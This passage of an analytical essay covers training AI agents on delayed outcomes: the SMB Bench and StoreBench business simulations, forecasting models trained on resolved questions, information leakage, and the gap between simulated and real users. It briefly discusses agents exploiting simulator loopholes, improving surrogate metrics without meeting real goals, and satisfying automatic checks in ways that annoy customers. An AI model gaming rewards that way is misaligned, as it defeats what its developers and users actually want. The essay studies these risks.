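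Silver and Sutton also want agents to pursue goals over months or years, including through steps that look bad at first. They expect better value functions to help agents learn from experience that is still incomplete. To keep the rewards in line with what people want, they suggest a second network that combines the grounded signals into one reward and adjusts the combination when users are dissatisfied. These adjustments could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did too much damage.

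The main difficulty is that the outcomes people care about are often unavailable. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from agents' work with users, notes that a deployed agent gathers vast amounts of experience but gets no automatic signal of whether its actions achieved the real goal. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), on estimating long-term effects from experiments, says that observing the long-term outcome is often "realistically impossible", leaving short-term measurements as the only option.

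Silver and Sutton's examples partly support this reply. Resting heart rate is a surrogate for health, and an exam result for the ability to speak Spanish. Both are better grounded than an expert's opinion of the advice, but an agent could still improve either without achieving the user's real goal. Their correction scheme would also have worked poorly for GPT-4o, because it relies on user satisfaction to correct the reward, and user satisfaction was part of the problem.

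The argument is stronger as advice about which early signals to choose. A signal based on what happened after the work, such as whether a customer came back with the same problem, makes it harder for an agent to succeed by merely looking good. It can also reward a strategy that no reviewer would have approved. The developer still needs some late outcomes to find out how well the signal predicts them.

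Silver and Sutton think that the time real-world consequences take may act as a "natural brake" on AI's ability to improve itself, and they give drug trials as an example. But as Athey and colleagues note, such trials typically rely on surrogates because measuring how long patients survive would take too long. AI developers can also shorten the wait by training on surrogates, but they then risk updating an agent dozens of times before anyone discovers that the surrogate was misleading.

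## Simulated outcomes and outcomes already on record

In a simulation, a customer's renewal decision can come a few hours after the agent starts work. Historical records also avoid the wait, because the outcome has already happened and the developer only has to hide it from the model until the model answers. Either way, a developer can train on the outcome itself instead of an early signal that predicts it. But a simulated customer behaves as its designer assumed, and a record shows only the result of the action someone took.

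### A wholesaler whose customers react slowly

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduced SMB Bench, a simulated food wholesaler where a language model does the buying for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, with a notebook it has kept since the first day. It can search the company's records, compare suppliers' prices and order stock.

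If the wholesaler delivers less than a restaurant ordered, the restaurant may order less over the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, that customer's orders drop by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by switching on protection, which automatically buys the missing food from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. This expense comes weeks before the benefit of keeping the customer's orders.

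Six businesses each run under three conditions. In the first, customers don't react to short deliveries. In the second, they do. In the third, they do, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. The model can't tell the conditions apart on the first morning. Its score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter, minus an estimate of the orders that disappointed customers won't place in the next 28 days. Without that deduction, a model could save money by letting customers down just before the quarter ended.

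Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs by 16 frontier models. A fixed buying rule that bases orders on recent sales made $6,412 a quarter. Only three models did better on average: Claude Fable 5.2 made $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and GPT-6 Astra $7,749. A hand-written program based on wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795.

Another analysis covered 323 quarters, run by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 21.4% of them, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In only 3.7% did it also protect all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but didn't act promptly in any of them. The 3.7% excludes protection that models switched on in the first two days, so it understates how well some of them looked after their customers. By Day 14 of the quarters in which customers reacted but suppliers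 stayed reliable, GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5% of customers' product lines. Still, many models received the delayed feedback and didn't change what they bought.

### Training from saved mornings

The simulator is deterministic, so replaying an old run's recorded decisions recreates any morning in it without calling a model. Bansal and colleagues used this to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They picked mornings between Day 60 and Day 85 from the frontier models' runs in four of the businesses. Qwen made four separate attempts from each morning to the end of the quarter, a span of 5 to 30 simulated days.

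An attempt earned a reward R of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Its score in the update was

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

where R̄ is the share of the four attempts that won. If one attempt wins, it gets +3 and the other three get −1. As in GRPO, a group with identical results teaches the model nothing. All the attempts face the same shoppers and the same late trucks, so luck plays little part in the comparison.

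Two other methods did worse. One scored attempts by their profit in dollars, and a crashed attempt counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made the other attempts from that morning look excellent even when they were poor. The share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the win-or-lose score. The other trained an older Qwen model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. In 24 tests starting from Day 60, the model broke down 17 times and never beat the original run, perhaps because the records left out the reasoning behind the actions.

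Bansal and colleagues don't report how long a simulated quarter takes, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Qwen made about 7.4 calls per simulated day and wrote around 6,000 tokens per call. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a day takes about seven minutes and a quarter about 11 hours, nearly 200 times as fast as a real one. At that speed, finishing a quarter from a saved morning takes between 37 minutes and 3.7 hours. The whole training run had four updates of 16 attempts each and cost $605.82. The four updates could fit into a day if the attempts ran in parallel, whereas four quarterly updates in a real business would take a year.

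Bansal and colleagues then tested the model on a business it had never seen, with the same instructions before and after training.

| Twelve quarters each | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Protection reversals per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost over $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The model became much more consistent at protecting customers. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about $700 to a gain of $3,700.

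Both versions lost money. The trained one spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, against $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, because it kept too little stock. Bansal and colleagues think an instruction that limited its stock to what would sell before a price cut was partly responsible. The choice of mornings may also have contributed, because no attempt started before Day 60 and so the model never practised the first two-thirds of a quarter. The researchers suggest trying earlier mornings.

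Better instructions seem to have helped more than training. On another business, which Bansal and colleagues used during development, the untrained model averaged −$8,599 with basic instructions and +$1,216 after they added rules drawn partly from the other businesses' records. Training raised this to +$2,419, but only because the untrained model had crashed in one quarter. Some of the gain from the instructions also came from fewer crashes.

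*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a second business simulation, shortened the practice tasks instead. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to run an online clothes shop for 7 to 15 simulated days, then tested it on new tasks lasting 30 to 45 days. The model's average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that made a profit rose from 3% to 72%. The model still scored below a simple checklist program on every task.

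Most of the improvement came from shipping orders on time and handling returns. The model still rarely changed prices or restocked. The new tasks also took place in the same simulated shop, which makes this an easier test than an unfamiliar business. (Human experts had 12 hours for each of these tasks, so even a person could run the shop 60 to 90 times as fast as a real one.)

### What came from data and what was assumed

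SMB Bench uses public data and advice from people in the trade, but no private company records.

| Part of the simulation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hourly shopper demand and empty shelves | A public dataset of fresh-food sales |
| Differences in prices and freight costs | US Department of Agriculture reports |
| Storage needs and shelf life | Guides from the University of California, Davis |
| Minimum orders and shared cash | Conversations with wholesalers |
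| Customers' reaction to short deliveries | A rule the designers specified |
| The cheapest supplier's decline | A rule the designers specified |

The benchmark therefore assumes the slow reaction it is meant to test. If real restaurants forgive a 10% shortfall, or leave for good after the first one, the model has practised with customers who react differently from real ones. Bansal and colleagues also chose delayed effects that were large enough to matter. They screened 42 candidate tasks and kept 18. One rejected effect, a reaction by walk-in shoppers, cost a careless buyer only 0.06% of sales in a typical store. Because of this selection, the results can't show how often delayed effects matter in a real business.

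An agent can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Raghuvanshi and colleagues searched 756 early runs and the simulator's code for loopholes, closed each one they found, and wrote a program that tries all of them again. That program now scores 0.04, while scripted programs that trade without using loopholes score between 0.46 and 0.76. The fixes protect well against known loopholes, but an agent could still find new ones with further training.

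Starting from saved mornings might reduce the dependence on assumptions if the mornings came from a real company. If each simulated day had a 1% chance of going differently from how it really would have, about 60% of 90-day runs would diverge from reality at some point, compared with 26% of 30-day runs and 5% of five-day runs. Bansal and colleagues haven't tried this, since their saved mornings came from earlier simulated runs.

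### Forecasting questions with known answers

A forecasting model can learn from real outcomes without waiting for them if it trains on questions that have already been resolved. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability, and the training system immediately scored it against the recorded result. The reward used the same squared-error penalty that FutureWorld applies to live questions.

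A second round of experiments added 100,000 automatically generated questions, for a total of 110,000. At FutureWorld's rate of about 320 usable questions a day, collecting that many live would take nearly a year.

On 1,265 later questions, the average squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when the trained model combined seven answers to each question. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202, and the market's odds scored 0.151.

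GRPO's usual way of scoring groups of attempts made the model overconfident. If an event is 90% likely, raising the forecast from 90% to 100% reduces the penalty by 0.01 nine times out of ten and increases it by 0.19 the other time, so exaggerating loses on average. But GRPO divides each reward by the spread within its group, which makes the small gain and the large loss count about equally, so exaggerating is rewarded on average. The share of forecasts within ten points of 0% or 100% was 39.3% with that division and 7.9% without it.

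Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, reports a similar experiment with a larger model. Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Before training, search agents researched every question and stored what they found. Training raised the model's score on a forecasting tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model was about as good as the best general models they compared it with. Without the stored research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the gain was only about three points.

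Both experiments gave the model its background information. Writing about the Polymarket work, Han and colleagues point out that a model trained this way gets no practice searching for information itself.

### How later information leaks in

Training on past events works only if the model can't see their outcomes, which can leak in several ways. For example, a search engine may give an article the wrong date, so that a report of the outcome appears in the background reading. Turtel and colleagues used another model to look for such articles and removed the affected questions from the test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of live search.

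The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, including some that ask whether a minister will resign by December. Those questions can have resolved by June only if the minister has already resigned, so every one in the collection has the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues limited their test to questions that were originally due to close before they collected the data.

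Repeating questions during training also leaks outcomes. By the second pass, the model has already been trained on how events turned out, and Turtel and colleagues found that it then severely overfits. They made a single pass through the questions in chronological order, so each outcome could contribute to training only once.

The Thinking Machines experiment may also have a leak. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. None of the test questions appeared in training, but a training question about July could reveal how something turned out in May. This may account for some of the improvement. In the Polymarket experiment, every test forecast is dated after the last training outcome.

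The supply of suitable questions is also limited. *OpenForecaster*, a post about Chandak and colleagues' project, explains that waiting for future events would delay any useful signal by at least weeks. The project therefore uses events that happened after the model's training data ends. A newer model's training data ends later, so it has fewer months of events left to practise on.

### Why a record can't score a different action

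A forecast rarely changes the event, so a developer can use one recorded outcome to score any forecast of it. If Dallas reached 84°F, the developer can score forecasts that gave this a 20%, 60% or 95% chance, even if nobody made them at the time. But the outcome of an action depends on which action is taken. Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow action a, and a record contains Y(a) only for the action somebody took.

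Betting on a forecast is itself an action. A large bet would have moved the market price, so the recorded prices can't show what it would have cost. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question at the recorded price plus a cent, and one share would hardly have moved the price. Their model made $52 and o1 made $39.

Suppose the billing agent also answers complaints about wrong invoices. It apologised to one customer, who cancelled a month later. Nobody can tell from the record whether a credit on the next invoice would have kept that customer. Comparing customers who got a credit with those who didn't can be badly misleading if the agent mostly gave credits to customers who were already angry.

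| Customers | Renewed after a credit | Renewed after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 angry | 50% of 180 | 30% of 20 |
| 800 calm | 90% of 80 | 85% of 720 |
| All 1,000 | 62% of 260 | 84% of 740 |

Credits raise renewals in both groups. But an agent trained on the bottom row would stop offering them, because customers who got a credit renewed far less often overall. If the record shows who was angry, the developer can compare customers within each group, though only 20 angry customers went without a credit. Giving credits at random would make the comparison fair, but it would measure only the effect of credits.

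In a simulator, a developer can go back and try a different action. Bansal and colleagues found 50 cases in which a model noted that it should hold more stock but usually didn't act on it. They reran those quarters with the extra orders, and the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A real wholesaler's records couldn't provide that comparison, but the figures apply only to SMB Bench's simulated customers.

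### How closely simulated users match real people

Many simulations for training and testing agents use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail service tasks. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

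The simulated customers were too easy to help. They gave complete details at once, rarely got annoyed and politely worked around the agent's mistakes. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of people's. An agent that trains with such customers gets little practice at drawing information out of impatient people.

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, except in the GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 47 and 67. In a trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more lifelike but lowered its overall score from 70.9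 to 64.6.

The automatic reward also often differed from people's judgments of success. It checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark, but an agent trained on this reward could still learn to reach the expected database state in ways that annoy the customer.

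The human side of the comparison is also imperfect, because the participants were paid to play customers from written instructions and had no real flights at stake. Real customers might be even less patient, which would make the gap larger.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to test it. For short service conversations, a developer could probably collect both within days. But a conversation doesn't show whether the customer will renew, and checking simulated renewal decisions against real ones takes up to a year. Even for outcomes that take 90 days, an agent updated in simulation every four hours would go through 540 updates before the first real results could show that its simulated customers were wrong.
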